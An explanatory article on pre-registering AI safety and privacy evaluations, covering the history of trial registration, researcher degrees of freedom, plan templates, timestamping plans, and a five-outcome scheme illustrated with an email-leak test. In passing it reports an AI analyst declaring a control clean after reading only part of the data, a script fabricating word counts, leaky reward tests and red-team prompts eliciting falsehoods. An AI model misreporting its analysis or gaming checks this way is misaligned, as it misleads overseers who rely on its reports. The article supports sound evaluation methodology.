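# Pre-registration and outcome classification in AI safety and privacy evaluations

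## What pre-registration is and why evaluators use it

Pre-registration means recording a study's claim, method, analysis and decision rule before anyone sees its results. Medical researchers adopted it first, to keep drug trials with unwelcome results from going unreported, and psychologists followed in the 2010s. Some researchers who test AI systems now write an evaluation plan in advance that fixes what the test will measure, what score will count as a pass and what they may conclude from each possible result.

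Suppose a company has trained a chat model on its customers' emails and hires an evaluator to find out whether the model leaks them. She gives the model the opening words of 1,000 emails, and it continues none of them word for word. The model may have memorised nothing, or the test may have been unable to catch a leak, for example because her script looks for 50 matching words in a row and someone had capped the model's replies at 40. The company hopes to hear that the model is safe, so if she waits until now to decide what the result means, she will already know which interpretation the company would prefer.

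### From drug trials to psychology

Trial registries began as a response to unpublished studies. Trials that find a new drug no better than the old one are uninteresting to publish and expensive for the sponsor, so the published record is biased towards the new drug. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) traces the first call for a registry covering all of medicine to a 1977 letter by Thomas Chalmers. In 1986, John Simes compared a pooled analysis of only published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with one of registered trials, and the two supported different conclusions. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 (National Library of Medicine, *ClinicalTrials.gov registered studies line graph*), but registration stayed largely voluntary.

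A scandal over the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, changed that. Between 1994 and 1998, a trial that became notorious as Study 329 tested the drug in adolescents. As Fernández-González recounts, an internal company memo in 1998 advised against disclosing the negative results because admitting that the trial had not shown the drug to work would be "commercially unacceptable". The 2001 article reporting the trial concluded that the drug was effective and that adolescents tolerated it well. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the maker, GlaxoSmithKline, for fraud over withheld evidence about the drug's effects on children, including evidence of a raised risk of suicide.

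Study 329 is also a standard example of outcome switching, which means changing what a trial set out to measure after it has begun. Its protocol named two primary and six secondary measures, and paroxetine did no better than a placebo on any of them. Melanie Newman reported in the BMJ in 2010 that the drug looked effective only on four new measures, which the researchers introduced after a first analysis of the data. Fifteen other new measures showed no benefit, so the four favourable results no longer look convincing when reported alongside the other 23.

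In September 2004, the editors of 11 medical journals announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) that they would consider a trial only if its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting after July 1, 2005. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed 20 fields to fill in, including the primary outcome, when researchers will measure it, and the target number of participants. The editors also complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" in the field for the drug's name. Such an entry fills the field without committing anyone to anything, and vague evaluation plans have the same fault.

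Psychologists turned to pre-registration mainly because published findings failed when other people repeated the studies, and less because whole studies went unreported. In 2015 a large replication project, the Open Science Collaboration, reported that 97% of a set of original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeats did, with effects about half the size, as Vaccaro recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). Suspicion fell on the way researchers analysed their data, so pre-registration in psychology emphasises the analysis more than medical registration does. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers specify the analysis in advance, post it where others can find it, and then report every analysis they planned.

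### Choices that change the answer

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) named the underlying problem "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the many small decisions a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to throw out, and which of several measures to report. They looked at how researchers in roughly 30 articles from one journal defined a reaction time that was "too fast" to count. Some cut the fastest 2.5%, some cut anything more than two standard deviations faster than the mean, and others cut anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher can easily settle on whichever one gives the result she hoped for.

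To show how far this can go, they ran a real experiment that produced an impossible result. Twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the average age was 20.1 years in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other (p = 0.040). By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a discovery. It means that, if there were no effect, data at least this extreme would turn up less than one time in twenty.

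The one-in-twenty figure holds only for a single test chosen beforehand. Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples in which no effect existed and counted how often a researcher with some freedom in the analysis would still find a significant one. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. On its own, adding ten more observations per group if the first test was not significant gave a rate of 7.7%, the option to control for gender gave 11.7%, and the option to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. A researcher who used all four would find a significant effect in 60.7% of the samples.

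Pre-registration deals with this by separating two kinds of analysis. A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed before they saw the data. An exploratory analysis searches the data for ideas worth testing later. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call the first prediction and the second postdiction. They give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment "will improve health", finds that one of five health measures improved, and decides that this one was the relevant measure all along. A researcher can do this without lying, because hindsight makes outcomes look more predictable than they were and people misremember what they expected. Presenting such a finding as a prediction is known as HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), which can also be unintentional, as *On “Confirmatory” Methodological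 Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out.

Pre-registration still allows exploratory analysis, as long as it is labelled as such, and Nosek and colleagues insist that exploration does not rank below prediction. For example, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open language models respond to stated scoring rules, fixed five hypotheses and their tests before the main run. It corrected for the number of tests so that the chance of even one false alarm among the five stayed at 5%. It labelled later analyses exploratory and gave no p-values for them.

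Ordinary pre-registration doesn't require anyone outside the project to judge the plan, but a registered report does. Researchers send a journal their question, method and analysis plan before the data exist, and reviewers assess them. If the plan passes, the journal commits in principle to publishing the study whatever it finds. Once the data are in, a second review checks that the researchers followed the plan and that their conclusions follow from the results. The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013. *Nature* limited it mainly to the behavioural sciences and cognitive neuroscience until June 2026, when it opened the format to every discipline it covers, as its publisher announced in *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026). Early review is appealing for tests of AI systems because a reviewer can object that a test is too weak while there is still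 time to strengthen it.

### The vocabulary of an AI evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does something harmful, such as deceiving its user or helping build a weapon, either on its own or when someone tries to make it. A privacy evaluation tests whether someone can extract information that a system should not reveal, such as a passage from its training data or the fact that a certain person's record was in that data. The email case is a privacy evaluation, but it is enough to introduce the working terms of both kinds.

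The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For the question "Does the model leak?", it might be the share of training emails that the model continues verbatim for at least 50 words when given the first 20. An evaluator who instead counted leaked names and phone numbers would have a different estimand and could reach a different verdict on the same model. A run is one execution of the test, in which the evaluator sends her 1,000 email openings to one version of the model under one set of settings and scores the replies. If she plans to use three wordings of the prompt and repeat each five times, the 15 runs make up a campaign.

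To check whether her test can detect an effect, she needs cases where she already knows the answer. For a positive control, a case where the effect is present, she could train a second copy of the model repeatedly on 100 invented emails until it reproduces them, then run her test on that copy. A negative control is a case where the effect is absent, such as emails that customers wrote after the training ended. If the test counts some of those as "recovered", something is wrong with the scoring. Perhaps the script is counting a legal footer that any model could guess.

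A gate is a condition, with a threshold fixed in advance, that a campaign must meet before it proceeds or before anyone accepts its claim. For example, an evaluator might require her test to recover at least 80 of the 100 invented emails before she runs it on the real model. Such gates can be very cheap. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) required its AI agents to pass a capability gate before registering the main plan, and the gate cost $8.76. Other gates apply after the results are in, before anyone accepts the claim. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines rules for cutting a model's reasoning short once its answer seems to have settled. It committed in advance not to relax its three gates, and it reported as its finding that no rule passed the most conservative one.

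The meaning of "gate" varies, though. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) uses the word for the decision document itself, which the researchers committed to their code repository before reading any results. In the narrower sense, gates and controls together help determine which of five outcomes a campaign can report: success, negative, narrowed, blocked or invalid.

### Why experiments on language models are so exposed

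Vaccaro compares three kinds of research by the time and money they take and by how many choices they leave the researcher. Experiments on people leave plenty of choices, but participants cost money and ethics boards take time, so nobody tries every variant. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but the test set and the scoring are fixed. In behavioural experiments on AI agents, another variant takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher still picks the model, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the treatment of refusals and the rule for reading an answer out of the reply. Hardly any of this appears in the finished paper.

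Her demonstration uses anchoring, the well-documented tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. She tested nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) under three conditions: a system prompt asking for a human-like persona, one offering an incentive, and no system prompt. She set the anchor at three distances, delivered it in three ways, asked five estimation questions, and analysed the answers with and without outliers. These choices give 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher could defend. She computed an anchoring index for each, where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

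The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative (the estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1.0 (more anchoring than people usually show). A researcher could therefore report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and describe the experiment truthfully in each case. She could even pick one model per family that showed the effect she wanted and report that the effect holds "across three models", which readers would take as a robustness check.

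Some of that spread does not come from the analyst's choices. The nine models may really differ, and so may the five questions, so even an honest study would find some variation. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The exercise measures how much freedom researchers have in choosing a specification, not how often they abuse it. But that freedom is large, and a reader who sees only one specification cannot tell where it falls among the 2,430.

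The low cost has also been used as an argument against pre-registration. John Horton and his co-authors, economists who use language models as simulated people, doubted in 2023 that it offers much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that the low cost is a reason to pre-register, because expense used to discourage researchers from searching through variants and something else now has to. Publishing the code, the usual remedy in machine learning, is not enough, because it lets others repeat the reported experiment but doesn't show them the variants the researcher tried and dropped. Her argument seems right for any study whose readers cannot rerun the alternatives themselves, and that includes most studies.

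Safety testing has the same weakness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how safety scores change with the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its prompts and tools. The choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect of the scaffold on safety or reverse it. In March 2026, the paper described pre-registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and the pre-registered studies of language models that appeared between July and November are still early examples.

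### When "nothing found" is the good news

Psychologists worry mostly about false positives, because they hope to publish effects. Careless measurement usually works against them, since noise hides the effect. In safety and privacy work, the developer usually hopes to find no effect, so careless measurement can help produce the result they want. An evaluation will find fewer leaks if its attack is weak, if it caps the length of replies, or if its script crashes without reporting an error and records a zero.

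This can happen without anyone cheating. An evaluator who finds an alarming leak will check her script line by line, but she will probably write up an expected result of zero leaks without the same check. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* adopted a rule of reading the raw records whenever a verdict was surprising. The rule is sensible, but an expected zero would not trigger it.

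The closest evidence on how interests distort reporting comes from medicine. DeAngelis and colleagues wrote that results which threaten financial interests are particularly likely to stay unpublished. A drug's side effects are closely comparable to a model's harms, because the seller of either would prefer that none be found. The published article on Study 329 reported the figures on suicidal risk in one table but concluded that the drug was well tolerated. The idea that AI developers treat their own evaluations this way is an inference from that history and from their incentives, and no one has measured it the way Simes measured missing trials.

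Pre-registration by itself solves only part of this. It stops the evaluator from changing the estimand after a bad result, or from running 15 variants and reporting only the one with the least worrying result. It does not fix a test that was weak from the start. Simmons and colleagues remark that null results have many possible causes, and one is an instrument that cannot detect the effect. The evaluator with the 40-word cap could write the cap into her plan, date it, follow it exactly and still get 1,000 meaningless zeros. If her plan also contains the positive control and its gate, she runs the test on the copy that recites the invented emails, recovers none of the 100 where she needed 80, and looks for the fault before reporting anything to the client.

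## What the plan fixes in advance and how the date is proved

An evaluation plan should be specific enough that two people following it separately would run the same test and reach the same verdict. The table below shows a plan for the email case. Its last column lists the choice that each entry takes away from the evaluator.

| Field | Entry for the email test | What the evaluator can no longer do |
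|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not recite customers' emails to someone who knows how they begin | Switch to an easier claim afterwards |
| Estimand | Share of training emails that the model continues verbatim for at least 50 words, given the first 20 | Count passages or names, whichever looks better |
| Model version | The version the company will release, identified by a fingerprint of its files | Test several versions and report the cleanest |
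| Prompts | Full text of all three wordings | Reword until the leak disappears |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, replies of up to 300 words | Adjust the settings until the result suits her |
| Retries | One after a network error, none after a refusal | Ask again until she likes the answer |
| Scoring method | A named version of the matching script, which ignores capitals and spacing | Tighten or loosen what counts as a match |
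| Exclusions | Emails under 70 words | Drop awkward cases once she has seen them |
| Sample size | 1,000 emails picked at random, 15 runs | Add or remove emails to move the percentage |
| Threshold | The claim fails if any run recovers more than one email | Decide afterwards how many leaks are acceptable |
| Stopping rule | Finish all 15 runs, whatever the first ones show | Stop while the result is good |
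| Pilot history | Two earlier wordings, tried on the copy trained to recite invented emails | Present the last of many attempts as the first |

Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro therefore asks for the exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", and for the date of access if the researcher uses the model through a provider's interface. She also asks for every prompt verbatim, because small changes in wording or format can affect a model's behaviour. If a second language model scores the answers, the plan should give that model's version and prompt, and a rule for cases it refuses to score.

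Sampling settings control how the model picks each next word. The best known is temperature. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and higher values make the answers more varied. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, fixed a temperature in their plan and then found that neither of their two models would run with it. They signed an amendment before the main run and used the providers' defaults. An evaluator can avoid this problem by sending one trial query with the planned settings before sealing the plan.

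The same study shows how much exclusions can change a result. Salomon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 12 programming tasks under four system prompts, one neutral and three describing a fictional person, and repeated each combination five times, for 480 answers. Six GPT-5.5 answers hit the length limit and were empty, all on one task and four of them under the same persona. One planned test compared the personas' effect on answer length between the two models. The team reported both p = 0.008 with the six answers included and p = 0.00003 without them. The plan's threshold was 0.0083, so the test passed either way, but only narrowly with all 480 answers.

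In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used a short rule for unusable answers. When an answer was unreadable, they tried once more with identical settings and dropped the answer if the second attempt also failed. They discarded a model if more than half of its answers were unusable.

Sample size includes the number of repeats as well as the number of test items. In the first series of *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, a model played each of four text-adventure games ten times under one fixed configuration. Under the plan, a game's outcome counted as stable if the same ending came up at least eight times, and three of the four games fell short. A study with one run per game could have reported a chance result even if its plan had fixed everything else in the table.

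The pilot history is easy to leave out because failed attempts seem irrelevant by the time a researcher writes the plan. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher tries 15 versions of a prompt and registers the last. That may be ordinary development work, but she may also have chosen that version because it gave the result she expected. A reader who knows about the other 14 can allow for that possibility.

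### Two templates

Vaccaro's template is a form for a single experiment, and the table lists most of its fields. It also covers experiments that deliberately vary something, such as the model. A researcher who wants to show that a finding holds across models must name all the models beforehand and report the results for every one. If the design depends on early results, she registers the rule for adapting it. In Vaccaro's example, she lengthens the context by 500 tokens (word fragments) if pilot accuracy falls below 20%, and switches to harder questions if it exceeds 90%. The researcher also attests that she has not begun collecting data.

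*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) lays out a six-phase procedure for a whole evaluation project, intended mainly for small and medium-sized teams without an established way of working. In the first phase, the team writes down why it is doing the evaluation, who will use the result, what the budget allows and what could go wrong. It then chooses and justifies a method and an analysis, and turns all this into a project plan. At the end of the third phase, the team registers the plan by filing it in a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, without sensitive details such as team members' names. Data collection, analysis and conclusions follow. *PREP-Eval* advises against using the procedure for very rushed evaluations, purely exploratory ones, and routine tests whose methods and criteria everyone already knows.

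The early phases make a team define success while it can still change the test. To illustrate this, Carro and colleagues applied their form to a 2023 study by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who had trained a system to write prompts that made GPT-3 produce false statements. The reconstructed goal was to raise the share of false statements from about 30% to above 70% with a reasonably diverse set of prompts. The share reached 74%, but the prompts were mostly about American politicians and Russia, and the goal included no measure of diversity. Whether the project met its goal is therefore a matter of opinion, and a numerical threshold for diversity in the plan would have settled it.

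The templates differ most in what they allow after registration. Vaccaro puts pilot tests before registration and asks for a full account of them. PREP-Eval puts them after registration, in the fourth phase, and lets the team adjust the protocol based on the results. In the fifth phase, the team looks through the data before running the planned analysis and may revise that analysis if it finds something unexpected, as long as it documents why. This is practical for a team that wants to understand its own product, but it gives weaker protection against a team that wants a particular answer, because the team can change the analysis after seeing the data.

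Both templates allow deviations from the plan. Vaccaro accepts them if the researcher clearly discloses and justifies them. In Carro and colleagues' template, the team's last task is to file a final report alongside the original plan and explain every deviation. Neither paper specifies which deviations would make a result no longer confirmatory. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* has a stricter rule, under which an unlogged deviation voids the gate.

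### Sealing the plan

A plan is useful as evidence only if readers can believe it was written before the results. Researchers have four common ways to prove a plan's date, and they often combine them.

The simplest way to show that a plan hasn't changed is to publish its hash. The SHA-256 algorithm turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. The evaluator can publish the string before the test and the plan afterward, which keeps her attack prompts secret until the test is over. Anyone can then compute the plan's hash and check that it matches the published string. A match proves that the text is the same, but the hash doesn't contain a date.

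*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes for 16 planning documents and the times at which the researchers' own computer saved them. The paper states that nobody else confirms those times and that depositing the files later cannot prove when they were written. It cites the logs of the researchers' AI sessions as supporting evidence. The first session in which a claim about either of the study's two benchmarks was posed began nine minutes after the first plan. A keyword search of the 1,504 earlier sessions found a benchmark's name in only two, both about an unrelated manuscript.

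The next step is to commit the file to version control. Software such as git stores successive states of a project, called commits, each with a date and a hash that also depends on the commits before it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives each plan a named tag in the project's history, so a reader can retrieve that exact version and recompute its hash. But git takes the date from the computer of the person making the commit, and the owner of a private repository can rewrite its history. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a study of a system that turns questions into database queries, acknowledges that its commit times are the researchers' own records. One of its registrations is in the same commit as the results it covers, so the history cannot show which came first.

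Some teams try to make software enforce the order. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a script that would block anyone from building or publishing the paper unless a plan predated the final experiment, but nobody had ever connected the script. The paper concludes that its git timestamp is "a record, not a gate", and adds that a researcher could not revise a prediction afterwards without leaving evidence. That last claim is too strong for any repository that only the researcher controls.

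A trusted timestamp relies on a record outside the research team's control. Under the RFC 3161 standard, an independent authority signs the file's hash together with the current time. OpenTimestamps, a free service, instead ties the hash to a block in the Bitcoin blockchain, whose date no single researcher can alter. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into programs, used both methods before its random assignment existed. Either method proves that the file existed by a certain time, but the file may be much older.

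The delay between submitting a hash and its inclusion in a Bitcoin block can matter when experiments take minutes. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps for each step of its work. For three steps, the block came between 5 and 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plan came first is the researchers' own logs. They could have avoided this by waiting for the block before starting each experiment.

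A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, stores the plan or its hash with a date that the registry assigns. The researcher can usually keep the entry private for a while. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of flawed anomaly-detection benchmarks, registered hashes with OSF at four milestones and made the entries public when the paper appeared. The evidence for the dates of changes between milestones still comes from private records.

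Readers should also check which date they are looking at. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) has five OSF registrations, and according to OSF's log, one was approved after the researchers had opened the data. As a second safeguard, the researchers created a single-use marker before each access to real outcome data and logged the access.

Hashes and timestamps cannot prevent someone from sealing ten plans that predict different results and later revealing only the one that came true. Registries make the other nine harder to hide. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo.

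None of these seals proves that nobody queried the model beforehand. Anyone can query a released language model at any time, whereas a drug trial has no results until it enrolls patients. A researcher can run the whole experiment from another account, register it the next day and then run it again, and every timestamp will be genuine. Vaccaro's attestation doesn't prevent this, but a researcher who had already seen results would have to lie about it in writing.

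### Two studies that tied the run to the plan

Sealing the plan also doesn't prove that the researchers ran what they had registered. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, the player model must eventually declare its quest complete, unreachable or still undecided, and the game software can check whether that is right. For the second series, the researchers committed their rules at 01:35:01 UTC on July 9, 2026, and the main run started 18 seconds later. The run's log contains the identifier of that commit and a flag showing that the files had no uncommitted changes.

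The eighteen-second gap matters less than the link between the log and the rules. It was short because the researchers had already written the rules and only had to start the run. They had also just completed a small trial of the system, so the commit is not evidence that nobody had already watched the model play. The log of a side experiment in the same series is flagged as modified, probably because someone was still working on an analysis script.

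The other two series differed in how formally they were planned. For the first series, the researchers drafted the rules after the run had started but before they read any of its output. For the third, they formally ratified the plan after an independent audit. The analyst was an AI model, Claude Fable 5, and the auditor was a separate instance of the same model. The auditor found that the analyst had declared the control condition clean after reading only about the first third of each set of narrations. The corrected plan stated in advance that finding no difference between the narrator's voices would be a publishable result.

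According to the paper, faking the order of events would mean fabricating hours of game logs. This claim seems too strong, since someone who controls the files could edit the commit identifier in a genuine log with much less effort. The researchers concede that they imposed the gates on themselves and controlled the timestamps, and they promise outside registration and cryptographic timestamps for the next series.

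Salomon and colleagues adopted stricter gates after mistakes in earlier versions of their project. In the first, they signed the plan on the day they collected the data, and their measures could not detect the subtle behaviour they were looking for. They then explained away the null result. In a later attempt, the plan was unsigned and full of placeholders, and it specified two models although the run used six. They also caught a proposed rehearsal script that generated fake word counts matching the result they expected, and the analysis would have treated those counts as real data.

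For the published study, they put five gates in front of data collection:

- Gate 0 reads the list of models from a locked file and aborts if its length differs from the plan. A chat message asking for another model counts as a proposed amendment, which needs a new signature.
- Gate 1 checks that the plan has no placeholders, that its hashes match the live files, and that the lead researcher signed it through an outside channel at least 24 hours earlier.
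- Gate 2 stops the run if the tasks are too easy or too hard.
- Gate 3 sets the number of repeats from the variation measured in a preliminary test.
- Gate 4 fixes the sampling settings and forbids anyone to read the answers during collection.

An AI agent ran the experiment, and the log shows that it repeatedly refused to start without the signature. It stopped again when a setting did not match the signed document. A person under deadline might have gone ahead anyway.

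The gates still left room for judgement. Both models solved nearly all the tasks, with average scores of 0.92 and 0.97 under the neutral prompt, so Gate 2 should have blocked the run. Instead, the team signed an amendment before the run that demoted correctness from a main outcome to a background measure. The change was legitimate because it came before the main data and appears in the record, but it meant the study could no longer detect a persona that improved the code. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that readers cannot verify the signature from the published files.

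### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

To address the problem of peeking, Thomas and colleagues propose that the researcher develop her prompts and analysis on current models, then register them together with a rule for which future models qualify. She then runs the registered analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. The rule must be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new release counts. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, so that she isn't forced to use an unsuitable model.

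To test the idea, they used two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In one, a language model judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The right answer was always no, because the reviews predate widely available chatbots. In the other, the model compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. There was no treatment between the two days, so the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. A dishonest researcher would want to find AI-written reviews in the first task, or a drop in calories after some treatment in the second.

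The researchers tried 11 configurations, with different prompts and settings, on 20 models from four companies. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diaries. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and in 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%, 95% confidence interval 58.2% to 83.7%).

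Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Across all the models they tested, before and after the registration, at least 60% of hacks failed even when the researcher deliberately chose the most promising configuration. When she used only one company's models, the figure was at least 50%, though the samples were small. The team also created real effects by resampling the diaries, and these survived a change of model about as well as a repeat on the same model.

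The 53% bar is low, however. With 100 diaries, a result needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 diary hacks did. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable diary scores, or 24%, were at or above 53%. These hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time, so a configuration that had worked once had almost no advantage. The advantage was larger for the reviews, where 12% of all scores reached the bar but 26% of hacks carried over. The protocol thus removed most of the benefit of searching, at least for these weak effects. The study is weaker evidence about someone who has tried hundreds of prompts and found a strong one.

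Waiting for a newer model without registering would not have the same effect, because the researcher could search again on that model. Four of the six models released after March 25 still had at least one configuration that worked. The protocol's drawback is the wait, which would have been a median of about ten days for a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

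The evaluator in the email case cannot use the protocol as it stands, because her client is asking about one particular model and testing a later one would not answer the question. But if the company hires her before it trains that model, she can register her plan with an outside registry before training starts. The registration date would then show that nobody had already tried the test on the model, because the model did not exist yet.

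## How results are sorted into five outcomes

When a campaign ends, the evaluator goes back to the claim in her plan and reports one of five outcomes:

- Success: the campaign was valid, and its result met the criterion registered for the claim.
- Negative: the campaign was valid, and its result did not meet the criterion.
- Narrowed: the valid evidence supports a smaller claim than the one in the plan.
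- Blocked: a precondition failed, so she never ran the planned test or never finished it, and she has learned nothing about the claim.
- Invalid: the campaign produced scores, but a fault in the instrument or the execution means that they do not measure what the claim is about.

Each outcome applies to a claim, so an evaluator must state a claim before sorting any results. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a claim to specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records an auditor needs and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the outcome. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet this requirement because it specifies none of these.

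The same result can be a success for one claim and negative for another. If the email attack recovers nothing, the company's claim that its model does not recite emails is a success, and a security researcher's claim that the attack works is negative. But an attack that misses its target does not always mean that a defence has succeeded. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examined whether data about how a service routes a query among language models reveals that the query concerns a sensitive topic. Its main measure of leakage per user reached 0.707, below the 0.75 the plan required, so the claim that the leak is that large was negative. None of its defences met their registered criteria, so the claims that they work were also negative.

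*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) tested whether language models on a provider's shared servers give repeatable measurements. Its three campaigns ran without technical faults, but all failed their reliability gates. This is a negative result for the claim that the models are reliable instruments. If a study had planned to use the models as instruments, the same result would mean the study was blocked.

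### Four questions in a fixed order

To find the outcome, the evaluator works through four questions and stops as soon as one of them settles the matter.

1. Could she run the test? If she lacked access to the model, or the test failed a gate that it had to pass first, the campaign is blocked.
2. Did the test run as planned, and did its controls pass? If a fault means that the scores do not measure what the claim is about, the campaign is invalid. If she departed from the plan in a way that leaves the measurement intact, she discloses the deviation and goes on.
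3. Did the result meet the criterion? If not, the outcome is negative.
4. How much of the claim does the evidence cover? If it covers all of it, the outcome is success. If it covers only part, the outcome is narrowed.

Researchers check whether the test was valid before they look at the result, because a broken test and a real absence of leaks can both produce a count of zero. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, adds that a fixed order stops researchers from deciding after seeing the results whether a fault invalidates the test. For instance, a company that hoped for zero leaks will easily believe that a brief server error did no harm.

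The order protects against this only if the researchers choose it beforehand. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in models that control robots, uses four questions and a "first-failing-condition rule", but its researchers wrote them after every campaign had closed and list them among the post hoc analyses. They did keep their negative pre-registered studies in the results, and they listed the studies with invalid gates and one that never reached formal evaluation separately as exclusions.

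Researchers often skip the question of coverage because they already have the answer they wanted. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained small language models on programming tasks with automatic tests that sometimes accept wrong answers. The plan was to count this flaw as benign if it lowered the models' scores by less than 1.5 percentage points on tasks held back from training, and the result met that criterion. The paper limits its conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. If the plan had made a claim about all models, the outcome would have been classified as narrowed.

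These labels apply to the whole campaign, and single runs need their own. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, labels a run "budget_limited" if the agent uses up its 48 actions without finishing, and counts it as a failure by the agent. If a technical fault stops a run, the run is labeled "infra_failure", does not count, and is replaced under a rule in the plan. A campaign can therefore be valid despite several faulty runs, or invalid even though every run finished cleanly, for example if all 15 used the wrong version of the model. The plan should set how many faulty runs make a campaign invalid, as Thomas and colleagues did with their 50% limit on unusable answers.

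### One email test with five endings

Under the email plan, the claim fails if any run recovers more than one email, and the evaluator must first recover at least 80 of the 100 invented ones. Suppose also that 800 of the real emails are in English and 200 in German. The test could then end in any of these ways:

| What happened | Outcome | What she can tell the company |
|---|---|---|
| She recovers 12 of the 100 invented emails and cannot find the fault before the contract ends. She never tests the real model. | Blocked | Nothing about the model |
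| She recovers 91 invented emails. All 15 runs on the real model recover none, but the server's log shows that it cut the real model's replies at 40 words. | Invalid | The zeros are meaningless, because a match needs 50 words |
| She recovers 91 invented emails. One run on the real model recovers 7 emails, and she confirms each match by hand. | Negative | The model recites more emails than the plan allows, which is a breach |
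| She recovers 91 invented emails, and no run on the real model recovers more than one. She then learns that her script garbles umlauts and could not have matched the German emails. | Narrowed | The model met the criterion for English emails, and the German ones remain untested |
| She recovers 91 invented emails, the script reports no false matches on emails written after training, and no run on the real model recovers more than one. | Success | This attack stayed under the threshold, which does not prove that nothing leaks |

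Blocked and invalid campaigns can have the same cause. If she had discovered the 40-word cap before testing the real model and had been unable to remove it, the campaign would have been blocked. She discovered it after the test had produced zeros, so the campaign was invalid. Invalid campaigns are more dangerous than blocked ones because they produce results that someone could quote.

The narrowed outcome is legitimate because the emails dropped out due to a fault in the script. If the script had worked and the German emails had leaked, she could not have dropped them and reported that the model is safe in English. The outcome would have been negative, because the claim covered all the emails.

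Published papers are less strict about this. *MemStrata* (2026), a study of a memory system for language models, tested whether other models could replace the one that reads the stored memories. It showed that GLM was worse by no more than the permitted margin but could not show this for Muse, so it makes what it calls a narrow claim about GLM. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) had registered a prediction that an effect would appear in at least 30% of trials in at least three of five subject areas, but the effect was concentrated in one, country populations. The paper reports that the criterion failed and calls the finding a "narrowing". In both papers, the part of the result that fell short determined the smaller claim. Such a claim counts as confirmed only if the plan included a separate test for it. Otherwise, it is a hypothesis for the next study.

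### Results that are valid but imprecise

The rule for the email test is based on the number of leaks, so it always gives a verdict. Suppose the evaluator had instead registered the claim that an attacker can recover fewer than 0.5% of all the company's emails. She samples 1,000 emails and recovers three, or 0.3%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the sample, runs from 0.06% to 0.9%.

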